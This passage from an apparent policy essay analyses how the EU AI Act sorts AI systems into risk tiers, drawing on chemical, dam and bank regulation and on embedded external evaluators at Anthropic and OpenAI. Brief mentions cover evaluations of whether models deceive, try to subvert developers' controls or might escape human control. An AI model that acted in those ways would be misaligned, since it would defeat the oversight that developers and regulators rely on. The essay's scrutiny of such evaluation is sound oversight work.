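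The harder problem is that auditors need a list from which to draw a random sample. Once Article 6 applies, an authority could sample the EU database's entries for systems that use the Article 6(3) filter. For systems outside Annex III, it would have to build its own list from company websites, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe did for start-ups, and from app stores and public contracts. This list would still miss systems that firms build for their own use.

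### A floor for the worst consequences

Random checks have almost no chance of finding a single catastrophic case. If one of the 40,000 systems could cause a disaster, a random sample of 300 would have a 0.75 per cent chance of including it. Drawing a new sample each year for ten years would raise that chance to about 7 per cent. Auditors would need to check 38,000 systems in one year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

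A consequence floor sets a minimum tier for any system whose worst plausible failure would be bad enough, however unlikely that failure is. It can cover such a system without anyone having to find it by chance. American dam regulators already ignore likelihood when they assign a hazard class. In Brazil, a floor based on potential damage would have kept the Brumadinho dam in the top group despite its low likelihood rating. A floor also prevents a regulator from treating a risk that is low only because of safeguards as inherently low. A provider with good safeguards might still get lighter duties, but somebody would have to keep checking the safeguards.

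For AI, the rule would need limits, because people can imagine a way for almost any program to contribute to a catastrophe. Lawmakers could base the floor on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a system controls physical equipment and how many people it could harm before anyone could stop it. For a general-purpose model, the relevant fact might be whether testers find a dangerous ability when they switch off the safeguards.

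If the floor moved 400 of the 40,000 systems into the high-risk tier, the extra duties would cost about €16 million at €40,400 per system, the top of the European Commission's forecast for certain high-risk systems. If the disaster in question would do €10 billion of damage, the duties would pay for themselves by cutting its probability by about one in 600. This favours the floor, but only if the duties help prevent the disaster, and documentation alone would not stop a robot from causing one.

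A floor also depends on regulators correctly judging how bad a failure would be. It would not have helped at Ka Loko or Spencer, where the hazard class was too low. Regulators would also have to update the floor, since a million new users can make a chatbot's worst case intolerable.

### Checking what firms report

After auditors exposed the errors in its chemical-security programme, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started checking firms' questionnaires by hand. It also identified 158 sites whose toxic chemicals could do the greatest harm, and had reassessed them all by April 2018, according to GAO. Starting with these sites was sensible because mistakes there matter most.

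The checks had gaps where false negatives were most likely. A site that registered for the first time and reported none of the listed chemicals got neither a manual review nor a visit from inspectors, so a firm could avoid both checks by leaving a dangerous chemical off the form.

An authority can check an AI provider's claims by using the product. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets national authorities obtain products under a false identity. An inspector could pose as an employer, ask for a demonstration of an office assistant, and see whether the sales staff show how well it ranks CVs. This would catch a provider that leaves recruitment out of its brochures but privately sells the product for that purpose. The inspector would need little more than a subscription and a few days' work.

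Using a product reveals less about what happened before it was sold. Checkers need the developer's records of its training runs to verify a compute total, and they can't judge a negative test result without knowing how many attempts the testers made and whether the safeguards were on. Developers could keep these records in a standard form and let an outside body check a sample, which would reveal fewer of their secrets than publishing the records.

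### Events that force a new tier

The chemical programme had two ways to catch outdated tiers. A site had to be reassessed when its chemical holdings changed, and DHS intended to collect new questionnaires every two years from sites in the top two tiers and every three years from other tiered sites. A rule triggered by an event prompts reassessment sooner, but a fixed schedule doesn't depend on somebody noticing and reporting the event.

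Officials at the environmental agencies told Black and Baldwin that changes in risk were hard to spot and often came to light through complaints. They also said that the government's drive to reduce burdens on firms was making this harder. For AI, regulators could require a new classification after events that are easy to recognise:

- the provider replaces the underlying model
- the system gains the power to act, for example by making payments
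- the provider starts selling to a new group, such as schools
- the number of users passes a set figure
- someone reports serious harm

The obvious objection is cost, because a provider that updates its software every week cannot commission a legal review each time. The AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, since changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Regulators could do the same for low-tier systems, so that routine updates within stated limits would not require a new classification.

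An expiry date would catch some of the changes that these events miss. Suppose 2 per cent of low-tier systems change enough each year to belong in a higher tier, and nobody notices until the next scheduled review. With reviews every three years, about 3 per cent of the tier, or 1,200 of 40,000 systems, would be in the wrong tier on an average day. Yearly reviews would reduce that to about 1 per cent, or 400 systems, but require three times as many reviews. A regulator could save money by reserving yearly reviews for systems that change often and those whose safety depends on safeguards.

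Such triggers can respond too late if they use past averages, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank, whose four-quarter average of assets lagged far behind its growth. The EU's notification rule for general-purpose models is better in this respect because it can apply before a model reaches the compute threshold.

### Registers of exempted systems

Black and Baldwin say a regulator can exempt the lowest-risk activities completely, exempt them on condition of registration, or apply a few standard rules to all of them. The AI Act uses both kinds of exemption, but oddly it requires registration only from providers that claim the filter, not from those that say their systems are off the list.

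Lawmakers could require a short registration for every system sold for use in one of the eight Annex III areas, even if its particular use is not listed. The firm would enter what the system does, who uses it and why it is not high-risk. Authorities would have a list to sample from, and competitors and journalists could spot implausible claims. Restoring the summary of reasons that the 2026 reform removed would also help.

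Firms would object that a public entry gives away information, though a few lines about a product already on sale should reveal little. A stronger objection is that a dishonest firm would not register, just as the owner of the fertiliser store in West, Texas, did not. But a missing entry is easier to prove than a wrong classification. If an authority found a recruitment tool on sale but not on the register, it would not have to argue about what counts as "preparatory".

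The register would also have to match other official lists, or authorities would waste time, as DHS did, chasing firms that had already reported. Using the same identification number for a product on every list would prevent much of this and let authorities connect a complaint about the product with its provider's claim.

### Publishing tests of the rule

Regulators can also test the tiering rule by randomly sampling systems from both the high and low tiers, and publish how well it sorts them. Suppose assessors examine 300 systems from each tier, without knowing which tier each came from, and find the following.

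| | Systems in tier | Examined | Found dangerous | Estimated total dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 10,000 | 300 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Low tier | 40,000 | 300 | 3 | 400 |

The rule's estimated sensitivity is 2,000 out of 2,400, or 83 per cent, but this is quite uncertain because the sample of 300 low-tier systems included only three dangerous ones. The true number of dangerous systems in the low tier could reasonably be between about 80 and 1,160. Even if the estimate for the high tier were exact, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 63 to 96 per cent. A regulator could narrow the range by taking a larger sample from the low tier or combining several years' results.

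Not telling the assessors the tier avoids the bias that may have affected the Healthcare Commission's inspections. It also matters that the people who run the system don't do the test themselves. In Black and Baldwin's survey, field staff were fairly happy with how their agencies dealt with low-risk sites, but staff in more strategic positions were less happy. Black and Baldwin observe that satisfied staff may be doing well or failing to think critically.

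In 2013 a research institute reviewed the chemical programme's tiering method for DHS and made 44 recommendations. GAO reports that by May 2018 DHS had acted on 39 of them or was considering how to. The other five required a new regulation, which DHS had expected to propose in October 2017 but had not proposed by July 2018. The list of 322 chemicals had not changed since November 2007. A review can therefore find an error in a rule years before anyone corrects it, especially if the correction requires a change in the law.

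The Care Quality Commission made the opposite mistake by changing its rules without testing them. In 2023 it introduced a new way of assessing hospitals and care homes at the same time as a new computer platform and organisational structure. Fenney and colleagues report that this left no capacity for its planned piloting and evaluation, and the regulator is now rebuilding the assessment model. They warn against confusing a pilot with a staged rollout, in which each stage begins before anybody has learned from the previous one. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to listed uses eight months before they apply to products. That interval could serve as a pilot only if the European Commission collects results from the start and can still change the later rules.

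Publishing a test's results could help firms game the rule if they revealed exactly which systems fall just below the line. Authorities could publish error rates and general findings without the individual cases. No test can settle which risks deserve priority. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, argue that this choice is unavoidably political.

### Evaluators inside the companies

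Some oversight of the most capable models has begun before they are assigned to a tier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because a model can do harm before release and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

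In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

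The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners are public officials who can lower a bank's rating or demand changes, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and their main power is to publish what they find. Even official powers don't guarantee a quick response, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners saw many of its faults but were slow to act.

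METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what close access can achieve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

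METR also questioned one of Anthropic's threshold decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a model can cross a threshold for ability while the overall risk is still low. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have found it much harder to challenge Anthropic's decision.

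Anthropic's redactions prevented readers from fully checking METR's reasoning about the pace of research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. The team may publicly explain the limits they worked under.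 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks it falls short of the promise, but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

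More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to prove or disprove. The chemical auditors could recalculate a distance with an official tool, but METR has no equivalent tool for most of what it assesses. Its staff may still notice an obvious failure, such as a monitoring system that misses some of a company's models.

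Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. It also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A levy on all large developers, paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, would fit that principle better than direct contracts. But spending on this scale makes sense only for a few developers, so embedded evaluation cannot replace tiers for tens of thousands of ordinary products.

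### Could the law do without tiers?

Lawmakers could also abolish the tiers and give every provider the same general duty to take reasonable care. Britain's main workplace safety law has worked roughly like this since 1974, requiring employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Firms can't avoid a general duty by staying just below a boundary, and lawmakers don't have to keep a list up to date. Such a duty could have covered the makers of nudifiers without an amendment.

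The drawback of a general duty is that a small firm may not learn what "reasonable care" means until a court decides, whereas it can look up whether its use is on a list. Inspectors would also still need to rank firms by risk, because they cannot visit everyone. Those rankings might be less visible than tiers in a law and harder for outsiders to challenge.

Another alternative is to make firms liable for the harm their systems cause. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to prevent it wherever prevention costs less, and it usually knows its product better than regulators do. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property or data, without proving that the maker was careless.

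Liability works badly for the harms that tiers are most likely to miss. A firm worth €5 million that could cause €500 million of damage can lose at most 1 per cent of that amount. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program may never know she has a claim, and the new product liability rules do not cover a lost job opportunity. If only one victim in ten can trace the harm and prove it, the firm bears a tenth of the cost. Compulsory insurance would help when a firm cannot pay, but insurers would then have to sort systems by risk to set their premiums.

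A combination looks more promising than either extreme. Lawmakers could keep the tiers for expensive duties and apply a few standard rules to every commercial system, such as naming a contact person, keeping a basic record of uses and reporting serious harm. If these rules cost providers €500 a year per system, the total for 40,000 low-tier systems would be €20 million a year. Putting them all in the high-risk tier could cost €1.6 billion at the Commission's upper figure. The reports would be incomplete, because some firms would ignore the rules and others would not recognise the harm, but authorities would get their first regular information about what happens in the low tier.
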